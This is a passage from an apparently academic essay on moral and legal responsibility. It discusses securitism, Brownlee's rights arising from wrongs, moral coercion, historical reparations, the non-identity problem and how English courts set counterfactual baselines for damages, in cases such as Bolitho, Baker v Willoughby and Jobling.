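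They also discuss what the philosopher Jacob Ross calls the *nonratifiability problem*. Suppose we change the timing of Knight's case so that nothing he resolves at noon will stop him from attacking Phil at one, but he can settle at noon that he will choke Phil instead of dismembering him. Securitism implies at noon that he ought to choke Phil at one. But at one he can immediately decide to walk away, so securitism then implies that he ought to do that. He knows at noon that the requirement to choke Phil will lapse before he can act on it, even if he does everything he ought to do in the meantime. It is hard to see how such a requirement could guide him.

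Cohen and Timmerman prefer *hybridism*, which combines elements of the rival views. In a short introduction to the debate, they describe a practical "ought" that takes an agent's faults into account. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later, though the act remains wrong.

That combination fits Knight's case quite well, because he could wrong Phil by choking him at noon even if that is what he practically ought to do. Hybridism leaves open how strong Phil's claim is, since it concerns what agents ought to do rather than what they owe to particular people.

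*Probabilism* develops another view, which starts from the idea that free action requires an open future. If there is no settled fact about whether Procrastinate would write the review, neither side can assume that he wouldn't. The view has some appeal, given the earlier doubts about whether there are facts about what people would freely do. It would also mean that Knight couldn't say with certainty that he would have dismembered Phil. But a very high probability of dismemberment would raise most of the same questions.

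### Katz on forestalling one's own wrongdoing

Katz agrees with the possibilists that Procrastinate should accept the review, but also with the actualists that his overall moral record will be better if he declines. He reaches this conclusion by comparing Procrastinate with Revolutionary, who tortured a child to gain the chance to save ten people.

The comparison is less convincing for Procrastinate than for Knight. Torturing a child is wrong whatever we think about actualism, whereas declining to review a book is normally harmless. It is wrong here only if Procrastinate has a duty to accept, which actualists deny. The difficulty is clearer in Katz's example of Leo, a firefighter. Two of Leo's comrades are trapped in a burning building, and it is his turn to go in. He knows that he will lose his nerve when he reaches them. If he declines, someone who has already taken more than a fair share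 of the risk may go instead. Katz's reasoning implies that Leo shouldn't decline. But the trapped men would surely want him to. It is hard to believe that he wrongs them by admitting that he will fail, although the colleague who takes his place has a stronger complaint.

Choking Phil is wrong even without such a theory. Katz's distinction between an act and a record can therefore explain why someone might be relieved that Knight chose choking, and even think slightly better of Knight's life as a whole, without thinking he was allowed to choke Phil.

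Katz also asks whether we can blame someone who did everything he could to avoid a wrong and committed it anyway. Captain MacArthur might have kept asking for a transfer, been refused each time and finally taken the bribe. Katz's main example is Dr. Yu, a scientist studying a herb that makes people violent but could become a life-saving drug. To learn how to remove the dangerous effect, Yu hires reliable bodyguards, takes a dose and goes to a party. A child's screaming enrages him, and he hurls a sharp object at the child, intending to kill. His bodyguards only just deflect it.

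Katz thinks this is plainly attempted murder under existing criminal law, since Yu was sane and meant to kill. Yet there is a strong case for acquitting him. He took the herb for a good reason and with sensible precautions. When a driver has an epileptic seizure and runs someone over, his criminal liability depends on whether he was reckless to drive in the first place, and Yu wasn't reckless in taking the herb.

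Katz answers that the driver did nothing voluntarily during his seizure, while Yu threw the object deliberately. A justified plan can also contain unjustified acts. In an example from Parfit, a criminal will kill a man's children unless the man agrees to appear in an obscene film. The man gives in, knowing that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into minor crimes. He is right to save his children, but the crimes are still wrong when he commits them.

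Katz then changes Yu's case step by step. A second Yu was born with the temper that the herb produced, and he also hires bodyguards. A third can't afford them, but he avoids provocation and undergoes therapy and even brain surgery. A fourth makes the same efforts as the third but eventually kills someone. Katz sees no principled difference between one step and the next, and the last man is an ordinary offender who tries to control himself and sometimes fails. If Yu's precautions excuse him, similar efforts seem to excuse many violent criminals. Katz concludes that there must be a line between the excusable and inexcusable cases, but admits he can't find it.

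Knight, who used what he had learned about managing his anger, is much like the last of these men. His efforts at self-control may reduce his blame for the choking, and perhaps his punishment, but not the harm it did to Phil. If Yu's bodyguards had been slower and the child had lost an eye, we could think Yu almost blameless and still expect him, rather than the child's family, to pay for the treatment.

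## Wrongs already done and the claims they leave behind

Knight could have gone home at any time before he attacked, but no one can still avoid a wrong that has already happened. Everyone, including the wrongdoer, has to act in the situation it created, and some acts that were forbidden before may now be permissible or even required.

### The poisoner's injection

Suppose Mara has collapsed and the poisoner is alone with her. He has the antidote in a syringe, and she will die within minutes unless he injects it. Injecting her while she is unconscious would normally infringe one of her most basic rights, but here he is permitted, and even required, to do it.

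The poisoner may inject her because she needs the antidote and can't say whether she wants it. A stranger who found her beside the syringe would have the same reason to use it. The poisoning therefore makes the injection permissible only in the way that a snakebite would, by putting her life in danger. Her claim not to be injected gives way to her own interests, but she can reassert it as soon as she is able to. If she wakes up and refuses the antidote, neither man may inject it. If she says she would rather wait for the nurse coming up the stairs, and there is time, the poisoner has to put the syringe down.

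Suppose the poisoner's injection of the antidote damages a nerve and leaves two of his victim's fingers numb, so that her life scores 92 instead of the 95 it would have scored if the antidote had worked without mishap. A stranger who gave the injection with reasonable care would probably owe her nothing for the fingers. The poisoner does owe her for them, because she needed the injection only as a result of what he did. She would have scored 100 if he had never poisoned her, so he owes her for all 8 units. Raising her from 20 to 92 justifies the injection, but it doesn't reduce what he owes her.

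The same is true of the sale of the antidote. Mara was sensible to pay, but her agreement to the sale doesn't entitle the poisoner to keep the money. The innocent chemist could keep the money if he had sold it to her. Likewise, Enoch's Badguy can't keep what Goodguy paid him to avoid a beating.

The poisoner may also have to bear costs that a stranger could decline. Suppose another antidote would leave Mara's fingers unharmed but costs £20,000. We might not require a passer-by to spend that much to protect two of her fingers, but it is much easier to justify requiring it of the poisoner.

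The injection, like the rescue of the woman pushed in front of a car, counts against the strict version of the no-advantage principle, because Mara's claim against being injected is weaker than it was. Both cases are consistent with the narrow version.

This view is harder to defend in another case. Suppose the poisoner invented the antidote and wanted to test it, but Mara refused to take part in his trial. He poisons her so that he will have to inject it, and the plan works. Forbidding the injection would be an absurd way to protect Mara, since she would die. We can deny him any profit from the results and make him compensate her, but he has still gained a permission he could not have obtained honestly.

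### Rights that only a wrong could produce

According to Brownlee, in *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, wrongdoers sometimes gain not only permissions but also new claims against other people, which they could not have acquired by behaving well. She excludes rights like the right to a fair trial, which people have all along but can use only when accused of something. She also excludes rights that a person gains through wrongdoing only by chance. A fraudster who meets his partner in prison gains rights as a partner, but he could have met her somewhere else.

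In one of Brownlee's cases, Sameer needs a scarce treatment to stay alive and steals the first dose, although a fair procedure allocates the treatment. He had no right to take it. But suppose that stopping now would kill him slowly and painfully, whereas he would have died quickly without the first dose, and that nobody else can use the remaining doses. Brownlee thinks he then has a right to finish the course. In another case, Stella kidnaps a child, Jenny, and raises her well for many years. Stella may eventually have a right to remain Jenny's parent, especially if Jenny wants this and it is good for her.

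In a third case, Raja locks herself in a room with Marie and throws the key out of the window because she wants Marie's company. Marie may be justified in shunning her at first. As the hours pass, though, Raja can demand that Marie treat her decently and help find a way out, and eventually even share her food and water.

Brownlee relies on Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when one of their interests is strong enough to place other people under a duty. The theory allows for that interest to have arisen from a wrong. A wrong can change people's interests so much that it would be worse to ignore the change than to accept it. The wrong then causes the new right but does not justify it.

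Many wrongs have no such effect. Someone who has been slowly poisoning a man for months doesn't acquire a right to continue. Brownlee finds no single feature that separates her cases from this one, but she identifies several that do so in combination. Expectations that were illegitimate at first can become legitimate if they last long enough and people build their lives around them. People also invest labour, skill and part of their identity in a home or a relationship. And one person's right can rest on someone else's interests, which philosophers call *piggybacking*. A judge's right to pass sentence, for example, exists mainly for the sake of the public. Likewise, Stella's right to remain Jenny's parent can rest entirely on Jenny's interest in keeping her, provided that Stella is an adequate parent and the arrangement is both in Jenny's best interests and what Jenny wants.

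One objection is that an impostor who takes a robe from a judge's chambers doesn't become a judge by deciding cases well for years. Brownlee agrees, but she thinks correct procedure matters less in some roles than in others. For example, a medically trained person without a licence may treat the sick during an epidemic in a war zone. In her view, being a parent also depends more on competence than on how one acquired the role.

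She admits that people can exploit this. A parent who has the child during a custody dispute has a reason to delay the proceedings, because the longer the child lives there, the stronger the case for leaving the child there. The delay changes what is best for the child as well as the evidence about it.

Brownlee considers two ways to avoid her conclusion and thinks both fail. The first is to say that competing claims always defeat rights like Stella's. But Stella's right derives from Jenny's, so Jenny's right to stay would always have to lose too, which would make it hardly a right. The second is to deny that rights can arise from serious wrongdoing. Brownlee replies that people keep some basic claims however badly they behave, and that forfeiting a right is different from never acquiring it.

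She therefore limits these rights instead of denying that they exist. They need not be exclusive, so Stella can be Jenny's parent without fully displacing the original parents. Nobody has a prior right to commit the wrong, and others should intervene before the victim's interests have changed too much. The wrongdoer must still apologise, compensate and repair, as far as this is compatible with the victim's new interests.

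With those limits, most of her cases fit the narrow version. If a court lets Jenny stay, it does so for Jenny's sake. Her original parents may lose their claim to bring her home, but their claim against Stella for the lost years grows, and Stella can't reduce it by pointing out that Jenny now prefers her. It is still uncomfortable that Stella keeps the child. Cohen's point about the kidnapper applies here too. "Jenny is settled here" is a good argument when Jenny or a social worker makes it, but Stella ought to be ashamed to make it. The conclusion about what should happen to Jenny is the same whoever makes the argument.

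Sameer is harder to defend, since his right rests on his own interests. His defence depends heavily on the assumption that nobody else can use the remaining doses. Suppose instead that they would still save the patient whose first dose he took. Stopping now would give Sameer a worse death than if he had never begun, but he exposed himself to that death by stealing from her. Under the narrow version, he therefore can't use it against her claim to the treatment.

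People can also gain rights through wrongs that others commit. In Brownlee's examples, two teenagers whose families force them to marry may grow close, have children and acquire real claims as spouses and parents. A student who got his place because the university discriminated against better-qualified applicants is entitled to finish his degree if this comes to light only in his final year. The no-advantage principle doesn't threaten these rights, because their holders did not commit the wrongs. Brownlee thinks an innocent buyer of a stolen bicycle may also have a right to keep it, but the buyer is in a weaker position because the original owner's right may take priority.

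### Who should bear an unavoidable harm

Marie can share her water with Raja while there is enough for both. If there is only enough for one, drawing lots seems perverse, because Raja is the reason they are locked in. Farrell, in *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?*, offers a principle that explains why. Suppose someone knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to either harm him or suffer harm herself. Justice then allows her to choose that he bear the harm, as long as it isn't radically disproportionate to what she would otherwise suffer. Farrell bases this principle on fairness, not on which choice would have the best consequences.

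Farrell illustrates its scope with five climbers who pay for a large, storm-worthy helicopter to collect them from the top of a rock formation. To save money, the owner, who is also the pilot, brings a smaller one. A storm breaks as he lands. The small helicopter can safely carry only five of the six people, so someone has to spend the night on the rocks. The owner suggests that the climbers draw lots among themselves, but one of them, who can fly a helicopter, points out that the owner could stay behind instead. Farrell thinks this is the fair solution. Even a lottery that included the owner would treat the shortage of seats as bad luck for everyone, although he caused it by breaking his agreement.

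Farrell's principle goes further than the no-advantage principle by allowing the loss to fall on the wrongdoer when somebody has to lose. It helps explain why the poisoner, unlike a passer-by, should pay for the expensive antidote.

Farrell's main subject is *contrived self-defence*. A man wants to injure a woman without going to prison for it, so he makes a remark that he knows will provoke her into attacking him, planning to hurt her while fending her off. The remark is mild by ordinary standards and she could ignore it, but she attacks him to teach him a lesson. He may seem to have lost his right to defend himself, since he set up the confrontation.

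Farrell reluctantly disagrees. The woman's attack was wrongful and she freely chose it, so she shares responsibility for the fact that one of them must get hurt. The man keeps his right of self-defence, but under stricter limits than an innocent victim would face. He must be very careful to use no more force than he needs, and he should pay some of the cost of her recovery, possibly all of it. If her reaction was entirely beyond her control and the man was counting on that, Farrell thinks he alone would be responsible and would have no right to resist.

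This fits the narrow version well. The man justifies defending himself by citing *her* attack, which is her wrong. He would be relying on his own wrong if he used the attack to avoid liability for his part in provoking it. If she couldn't help attacking him, she has done no wrong that he can cite, and the danger he faces is entirely his own doing.

*Contrived Self-Defense* considers a deadly version. Mike plans to kill Don, a bad-tempered member of a rival gang who always carries a gun. Mike insults him, waits until Don draws the gun, and shoots him dead. The article argues that the killing is both permissible and wrong. On this argument, it is permissible because Don could have walked away but instead responded to an insult with a lethal threat. Helen Frowe's, Jonathan Quong's and Farrell's accounts of self-defence seem to support that verdict. The killing is wrong because we can properly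 blame Mike in part for Don's death, and we can properly blame someone for a bad result only if he acted wrongly in bringing it about.

Kimberly Ferzan, and Claire Finkelstein writing with Katz, take a harder line and argue that people like Mike forfeit the right to defend themselves by starting the fight. *Contrived Self-Defense* replies with a variation in which the plotter says nothing and lets his hot-headed enemy see him. It is hard to believe that he loses his right to defend his life just by turning up. Lisa Hecht takes the intermediate view that provokers forfeit some of their protection and must use less force than an innocent victim could. That seems reasonable when less force would work. But when only a lethal shot will save Mike, Hecht has to compare how responsible each man is, and Don may be more responsible because he overreacted.

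It may be unclear whether the killing itself is wrong or only the plot behind it, but this matters less than it seems for the claims that Mike's conduct leaves behind. Because Mike arranged the attack so that he could kill Don, Don's family can demand something from him that they could not demand from an innocent person whom Don had attacked.

### Hostages and human shields

Mike's plot changes what Mike himself may do, but villains can also change what other people may do. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan, 2014) analyses this tactic. In one case, a villain threatens to kill fifty hostages unless you kill an innocent person she has a grudge against. In another, a villain is about to kill an enemy and knows that you will shoot her if she tries, so she holds three children in front of her. You can then stop her only by shooting through the children.

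Bazargan calls this *moral coercion*. The villain deliberately makes it impossible for you to prevent both of two harms to other people, expecting you to choose the lesser one, which is the one she wants. The hostage-taker does this by making a threat, and the villain with the shield does it by physically arranging the scene. The tactic works only on people who care what happens to others, so the children would be useless as a shield against someone who didn't mind them dying.

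With fifty lives at stake, you may be permitted, or even obliged, to kill the innocent person. In Thomson's terms, you would infringe her claim without violating it. Bazargan argues that she still has a claim to compensation, and that she may even defend herself against you. But she should seek compensation from the villain first, because the villain could have prevented both harms and you could prevent only one. If she can't get it from the villain, you may have to pay.

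Bazargan imagines a bomb that lands near thirty children in an alley. You can save them only by throwing it towards a lone bystander, whom it will kill. In one version, a villain dropped the bomb because she wanted the bystander dead and guessed what you would do. In the other, a bomb left over from a war happened to roll off a roof. The two cases could look identical to you. Bazargan concludes that you are equally responsible for the bystander's death in both. Having limited options reduces your responsibility, but it makes no further difference that a villain coerced you by limiting them. The villain's presence does affect who should pay compensation, because she is more responsible than you.

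Bazargan offers two reasons for not giving in too easily. First, if the villain intends the bystander's death, you should give that death the weight of an intentional killing, even though you merely foresee it. Second, people have some latitude to refuse to be used for evil ends, which can be decisive when the two harms are close in weight. Neither reason applies when the bomb falls by accident.

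The hostages' claims against the villain remain just as strong. Suppose she holds a single child in front of her while preparing to blow up a crowded train, and you rightly shoot through the child to stop her. The passengers' lives outweigh the child's claim against you. But the villain owes the child's parents no less because you fired the fatal shot, or because the shot was justified. It was justified only because of what she was doing. Farrell's principle supports the same conclusion, since the villain wrongfully made it unavoidable that someone would be harmed.

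If anything, the hostages gain a further complaint. Endangering people can be permissible when the risk is small and the purpose important enough. But Bazargan holds that if the purpose is wrongful, the robber wrongs her hostages by endangering them, however unlikely they are to get hurt. So a hostage who leaves the bank unhurt, and would have had no better an afternoon at home, has a complaint against the robber even if there was no harm according to the CCA.

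### What the wrongdoer gained

A wrong can leave the wrongdoer better off as well as the victim worse off. Suppose Mara's savings, which the poisoner now has, raise the score of his life from 70 to 80. He later regrets what he did and returns the money, which takes him back to 70. He would have stayed at 80 if he had kept it, so the CCA implies that he harms himself by 10 by returning it.

In *Willingly Making Reparations, Loss of Unjust Advantage, and Counterfactual Comparative Harm*, Gillham finds this implication unattractive and argues that people who willingly make reparations don't harm themselves, because losing an unjust advantage isn't a harm. Gillham concedes that some objections to this argument are stronger than others. If Gillham is right, a natural extension is that the poisoner can't raise his own baseline by taking Mara's money, just as Knight can't lower Phil's by planning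 something worse. The duty-based baseline gives the same result, because once the poisoner has the money, the permissible thing to do is return it, so returning it leaves him where he ought to be.

It is still implausible that he loses nothing. If the money pays for heating, he will be colder without it, and losing it in a flood would make him just as cold as losing money he had earned. We could say instead that returning the money leaves him worse off but gives him no complaint, as with Robin and the golf clubs. That is enough for the no-advantage principle, which only has to rule out using his loss as a reason for Mara to get less.

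The argument from unjust advantage also covers only part of the debt. The poisoner owes Mara compensation for her numb fingers because he injured her, even though he gained nothing from the numbness. He may have to pay her with money he earned honestly, which wouldn't be giving up an unjust gain.

### Injustices that outlive the people involved

Such debts are much harder to trace when the original wrongdoers and victims are dead. Lambrecht (2026), in *Reparations, Relational Equality, and Causation*, describes two popular approaches. On *harm theories*, living people can claim reparations for harms that a past injustice causes them. On *inheritance theories*, they can claim goods they had a right to inherit but didn't receive because of the injustice. Alexander Motchoulski objects to both approaches because so much has happened since the injustice that we can't know which present losses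 it caused. If we guess wrongly, we either burden people who owe nothing or deny reparations to people who should have them, and he regards both mistakes as wrongs in themselves.

Motchoulski therefore bases reparations on present inequality. On his view, members of a group can claim reparations if society treats the group as inferior because of a past injustice. Lambrecht finds "because of" ambiguous. If it means "caused by", we need to know whether the injustice produced today's inequality, which is just as uncertain as whether it produced today's losses.

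Lambrecht also thinks it isn't enough for the injustice to have *contributed* to the inequality. Alexander the Great's conquest of Persia is part of the long history behind racial inequality in the United States, but reducing that inequality wouldn't be reparation for the conquest. In another of Lambrecht's examples, a driver trespasses by parking in your driveway and blocks your car, so you take the bus to work, and a terrorist attack on the bus leaves you seriously injured. The driver owes you something for the trespass, but not for the injuries.

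Lambrecht uses the driveway to illustrate causes that contribute without making a difference. But the parked car did make a difference, because without it you would have driven and avoided the attack. The example therefore also counts against using the CCA to measure what the driver owes, since the CCA makes him liable for all your injuries. The no-advantage principle stops the driver from using his trespass to reduce what he owes, but it doesn't make him answerable for every misfortune that follows.

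Lambrecht's own proposal drops the causal requirement. Members of a group can claim reparations if the past injustice wronged *them* and they can't be confident that others recognize them as equals. They should receive assurance of their equal moral standing. The proposal needs an explanation of how an injustice can wrong people who were not yet alive, and Lambrecht mentions several. According to Rahul Kumar, slavery wronged Black Americans as a type of person by expressing the idea that they are inferior, so it also wronged those born later. Douglas Sanderson argues that colonial injustices violated, and still violate, Indigenous peoples' rights to develop their own institutions.

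This seems a good basis for public acknowledgement and for measures that secure equal status. It helps less in deciding how much land or money to return, because that depends on what people lost. *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Winterbottom 2012) defends the harm-based approach and holds that corrective justice, the repair of wrongful harm, needs a counterfactual notion of harm. The two approaches could work together, with the wrong explaining why there is a claim and the counterfactual comparison helping to set its size. But the comparison would remain as uncertain as Motchoulski fears.

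Time can also affect a claim whose history is clear. Jeremy Waldron's *supersession thesis* holds that circumstances can change so much that present demands of justice override demands arising from an old injustice. He applies it to land that European settlers wrongfully took from the Maori in New Zealand. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, answers that changed circumstances may end a claim to the land's return, but not a claim to reparation. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, also argues, against the thesis, that redress is possible.

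Harrison's distinction resembles the one between Jenny's parents' claim to bring her home and their claim against Stella. People who now live on the land may have nowhere else to go, which can be a good reason not to move them. In *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, Truccone reports Daniel Loewe's view that the legitimate expectations of today's citizens should take precedence over historical claims to territory. Brownlee similarly thinks that individual settlers can gain a right to stay, or at least to compensation if someone removes them. But she denies that a conquering state gains rights merely because nobody was strong enough to stop it. Suppose a government has deliberately filled the land with settlers to make returning it impossible. The settlers' children can cite their need for a home, but the government can't use that need to reduce the reparations it owes.

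### People who exist because of the wrong

In all these cases, the victim's life might have gone some other way without the wrong. Brownlee describes someone, Lisa, who would never have existed without it. She was conceived when a man called Brett raped her mother.

Derek Parfit called the difficulty this creates the *non-identity problem*. Each of us developed from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a child at a different time, that child would almost certainly have been someone else. The problem extends far beyond cases like Lisa's. Slavery and colonial conquest changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. Without those injustices, most of the victims' descendants alive today would not exist.

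Suppose that Lisa's life is worth living. The CCA has to compare it with W(*b*), but Lisa would not have existed without the rape. Some philosophers think she would then have had no level of well-being, and others think it would have been zero. Either way, it isn't true that she would have been better off, so the CCA implies that she was not harmed. The duty-based baseline, W(*d*), has the same problem, because Lisa would not have existed if Brett had acted permissibly. We also can't compare Lisa with how she was before the rape, since she did not exist then.

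The no-advantage principle still limits what Brett can say in his defence. Lisa's mother existed before the rape, and Lisa's existence doesn't affect her mother's claims against Brett. However much she loves her daughter, Brett can't deduct that happiness from what he owes her. He also can't defend himself against Lisa by saying that she owes him her life. But the principle doesn't give us a figure for any harm to Lisa. With Phil, we could set aside what Knight was going to do and use Phil's unharmed level of 100 as the baseline, but if we set aside what Brett did, Lisa doesn't exist and we have no baseline for her.

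Many complaints that seem to raise the problem are about a later act. Imagine a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has promised to buy her as a slave. She would not exist without that bargain, so if her life is worth living, the CCA implies that the bargain did not harm her. But once she is born, her parents can refuse to hand her over, and the buyer can refuse to enslave her. Handing her over and enslaving her each have an ordinary baseline, in which the same child grows up free. The buyer can't appeal to the bargain to justify keeping her.

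Unpaid debts work in a similar way. Suppose a government owes compensation to a woman it once enslaved, and still hasn't paid when her daughter is born. From then on, this same child could have a life in which her mother receives the money. If the government keeps refusing to pay, the daughter may be worse off than if it had paid, and she may also inherit her mother's claim. The same argument applies to her own children, although the effect of the money becomes harder to estimate with each generation.

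Unruh's hybrid account helps with some complaints about the wrong that brought someone into existence, because it counts ill-being as a harm without comparing it with anything. If a doctor's wrongdoing leads to the birth of a child who is in constant pain, the pain is a harm to the child even though no painless life was available. The account is less helpful if the person is reasonably happy but the injustice that led to her existence also left her people poor or despised, because she suffers no ill-being and was never better off than she is now.

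Truccone reports David Heyd's view that we can't avoid the non-identity problem by appealing to groups. Kumar's argument may escape that objection, because it depends on what slavery expressed about each person of a certain type rather than on any loss to a group, and an insult can apply to someone who would not have existed without it. If Kumar is right, a descendant of slaves can have a claim to be treated as an equal and to have the wrong acknowledged, even though nobody can calculate what she lost because of slavery.

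## How courts fix the baseline for damages

To set damages, a court must decide what would have happened without the wrong. English and American judges have therefore faced most of the problems that Knight, Vince and the poisoner raise, usually in cases about road accidents, fires and hospitals. Their decisions are some evidence of what people find fair after hearing both sides. But many rest on rules of proof, or on reasons specific to one kind of claim, and those decisions are weaker evidence of what one person owes another.

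### The ordinary rule

In an 1880 case, a judge described tort damages as the sum that puts the injured person where he would have been if he had not suffered the wrong. The aim of contract damages since 1848 has been to put the claimant where she would have been if the other side had performed. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, reads these statements literally and argues that the baseline is normally what *would* have happened without the wrong, not what should have happened or how things were before. The ordinary rule therefore closely resembles the CCA.

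In Teng's example, A carelessly destroys B's bicycle, which C would otherwise have destroyed innocently later that day. Under the ordinary rule, B has lost nothing, although A has still wronged B. Teng calls the wrecked bicycle a "candidate-loss", which becomes a loss only if B would still have had a bicycle without A's carelessness. Edelman, then a judge in Western Australia, also insists in *Unnecessary Causation* (2014) on separating whether someone committed a wrong from whether the wrong caused any loss.

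The phrase "without the wrong" leaves open what the defendant would have done instead. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wanted courts to subtract the wrong and add nothing, however likely some replacement was. Teng answers that this is impossible, because if we take away a driver's excessive speed, we have to imagine him driving more slowly, taking the train or staying at home. So a court has to ask what this defendant would have done. If he would have done something just as bad, the ordinary rule, taken literally, gives him the discount that Knight wants.

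### The doctor who did not come

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, faced this difficulty in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in St Bartholomew's Hospital with croup when his breathing failed and his heart stopped, causing catastrophic brain damage. The senior doctor responsible for him, Janet Horn, had not come to see him, and the health authority accepted that this was a breach of duty. But a visit would have helped only if someone had put a tube into his windpipe before the collapse, and Dr Horn said that she would not have done so.

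Spencer (1998), in *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, asks what would have happened if the doctor had done what she ought to have done, whether that would have prevented the injury, and, if not, whether the injury *should* have been prevented. The last question deals with a further breach. If Dr Horn would have come but negligently failed to use a tube, the health authority couldn't use that second failure as a defence to a claim about the first. If leaving the tube out would have been proper, Patrick would have suffered the same injury without any breach, and his claim would fail.

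The claim in *Bolitho* failed. As *Case analysis* (2002) explains, not using a tube would have met the standard of care, so the claimant had not proved that Dr Horn's absence caused the injury. The courts judged this by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is generally not negligent if she does what a responsible body of doctors would support. The result therefore depended partly on how far judges should defer to medical opinion, which is a separate issue from baselines. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) notes that the test had attracted considerable criticism. Because the claim failed, nobody in *Bolitho* had to pay damages based on a breach that never took place.

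Suppose a doctor wrongly fails to visit Nadia, who can never work again as a result. Treatment would have saved her career, and she would have earned £20,000 a year for another ten years. We also know for certain what the doctor would have done if she had visited.

| If the doctor had come | Loss if we simply ask what would have happened | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| She would have carelessly withheld the treatment | £0 | £200,000 |
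| She would have withheld it for good medical reasons | £0 | £0 |
| She would have given it, but an unrelated illness would have ended Nadia's career after three years | £60,000 | £60,000 |

Nadia would have earned nothing in either of the first two cases. They differ only in whether the doctor's imagined conduct is wrongful, and that difference is worth £200,000 to Nadia. The narrow version of the no-advantage principle gives the same results, because only in the first of the three cases would the doctor be citing her own wrong to reduce what she owes.

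In a real trial nobody knows these facts for certain. English courts decide them on the balance of probabilities and then, as Teng says, treat the more likely version as fact. Suppose there is a 55 per cent chance that the doctor would have properly withheld the treatment and a 45 per cent chance that she would have given it. Nadia gets nothing, although her average loss is £90,000. If we swap the percentages, her average loss rises to £110,000 and she gets the full £200,000. Her moral claim seems unlikely to jump in this way. Courts need a rule for settling disputes about facts, but this one does so with some loss of accuracy.

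### Lawful alternatives

The second row of the table is an example of *lawful alternative conduct*. The defendant says he could have caused the same loss without breaking any rule, and would have done so.

Such an argument can succeed even when the loss is a person's liberty. Teng cites *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), in which the British government applied an unlawful secret policy on detention although it already had a lawful published one. If officials would have detained the same person for the same time under the published policy, he was wronged but suffered no loss that damages can compensate. This seems right as far as it goes, since he can complain that the government locked him up without lawful authority but can't say that he would otherwise have been free.

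However, the Supreme Court held in *Hemmati* (2019), another case about unlawful detention, that the government may not argue that it would have changed the law. Teng tests the rule with the example of a minister who isn't sure whether she may detain someone. Her advisers say she can detain him now or first pass a regulation that makes it clearly lawful. She detains him immediately, and the detention turns out to be unlawful. She would obviously have passed the regulation first if she hadn't, but under *Hemmati* she can't rely on that fact.

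Teng argues that people have to be able to act on the law as it stands, and that a minister who rewrites it afterwards is like a chess player who changes the rules when she is losing. Teng adds that allowing this would give the state a defence that no private person has. These are good reasons, but they concern public power. Passing the regulation would not have been a further wrong, so *Hemmati* gives little support to a principle about wrongdoing.

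Contract cases are less consistent. In *British Gas Trading Ltd v Shell UK Ltd* (2020), a seller failed to keep the gas reserve its contract required. The buyer argued that the seller would otherwise have used its power to reduce the required reserve, which would have reduced the amount of gas the buyer had to buy at the high contract price and saved it £61 million. The court refused to assume this reduction. It assumed that the seller had kept the original reserve, in which case the buyer would have paid just as much, so the buyer had lost nothing. Here the bar on imagined changes hurt the victim of the breach. Teng suggests that the bar holds people to the bargain they made, including its risks. But in *Berry v CCL Secure* (2020), Australia's highest court let a company that had used fraud to get someone to end a contract argue that it would otherwise have ended the contract lawfully. Teng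 sees no meaningful difference between ending a contract and varying it.

If the defendant could have performed in several ways, courts must also choose among them, as with Bob's voucher for one of three sets of golf clubs. In contract they use the *minimum performance rule*. Lord Justice Scrutton's example is a lease for seven, fourteen or twenty-one years that the landlord wrongfully ends after five. Damages cover only two more years, because the landlord could have ended the lease after seven. If the lease is worth £10,000 a year to the tenant, he gets £20,000. He gets no more even if he can show the landlord would have let the lease run for fourteen years, which makes his real loss £90,000. By the same rule, Bob's damages would be based on the plain set.

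Teng finds this hard to justify. The limited scope of the landlord's promise matters to whether he broke it, but not to how much the tenant lost when he did. In tort, courts have been more willing to consider what the defendant would actually have done. In *Robbins v Bexley* (2013), a council had neglected some poplar trees. It had previously pruned such trees more heavily than the law required, and the court accepted this as evidence that it would have done so again.

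So the law doesn't settle whether the baseline should be the least generous lawful act or the most likely one. But even under the minimum performance rule, Knight could not cite the job he could have taken from Phil, because the rule covers only ways of performing the duty he broke.

### When one injury follows another

In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg. A robber later shot the man in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued, in effect, that the man would by then have had no leg anyway. The House of Lords still held him liable for the lasting disability he had caused. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer's negligence injured a man and reduced his earnings. He later developed an unrelated spinal cord disease that left him unable to work. This time the House of Lords held that the employer's liability for lost earnings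 ended when the disease would have stopped him working.

The robber and the disease might call for different treatment. Suppose the injured leg costs the man £10,000 a year and the amputated one £15,000. The robber shot someone whose leg was already bad, so he owes only the extra £5,000. If the driver could stop paying on the day of the shooting, the man would receive £5,000 a year for a loss of £15,000, although wrongdoers caused all of it. Teng considers this shortfall a good reason to exclude other wrongs from the baseline. When a disease follows the accident, nobody is responsible for the rest of the loss, and no second wrongdoer can shift part of the cost back to the victim.

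This reasoning covers more than the no-advantage principle does. The driver in *Baker* relied on another man's wrong, the shooting, rather than his own. The law is therefore some help with Bowen's hitman, who had an admirer waiting to do the killing for him. In Teng's version of the two gunmen case, both are careless hunters. Each is liable for the whole loss, and neither can use the other's wrong as a defence. Lena could make the same argument against Vince even if the other attacker were a stranger.

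An *earlier* wrong has a different effect. In *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1961), a driver carelessly hit a Rolls-Royce that already needed repairs because another wrongdoer had damaged the same panel. The second driver did not have to pay for the repairs. Edelman thinks this is correct because the second collision added nothing to the repair bill and the owner already had a claim against the first wrongdoer.

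Now suppose that the same man hits the panel twice and that repairing it costs £1,000. He could argue that he owes nothing for the first collision because the second would have made the repair necessary anyway, and nothing for the second because the car already needed the repair. If both arguments worked, he would pay nothing for damage that he alone caused, by the same arithmetic as in Vince's case. The rule in *Baker* defeats the first argument, so he pays £1,000 once.

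### Wright's test: if nobody had done wrong

A single principle may explain these results. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, calls it the *no-worse-off limitation* and applies it in two steps. A court should first ask whether the defendant's wrong contributed to the harm. If it did, he is liable unless the same harm would almost certainly have occurred without *anyone's* wrongful conduct. The second step resembles the duty-based baseline, except that it removes everyone's wrongs, not just the defendant's.

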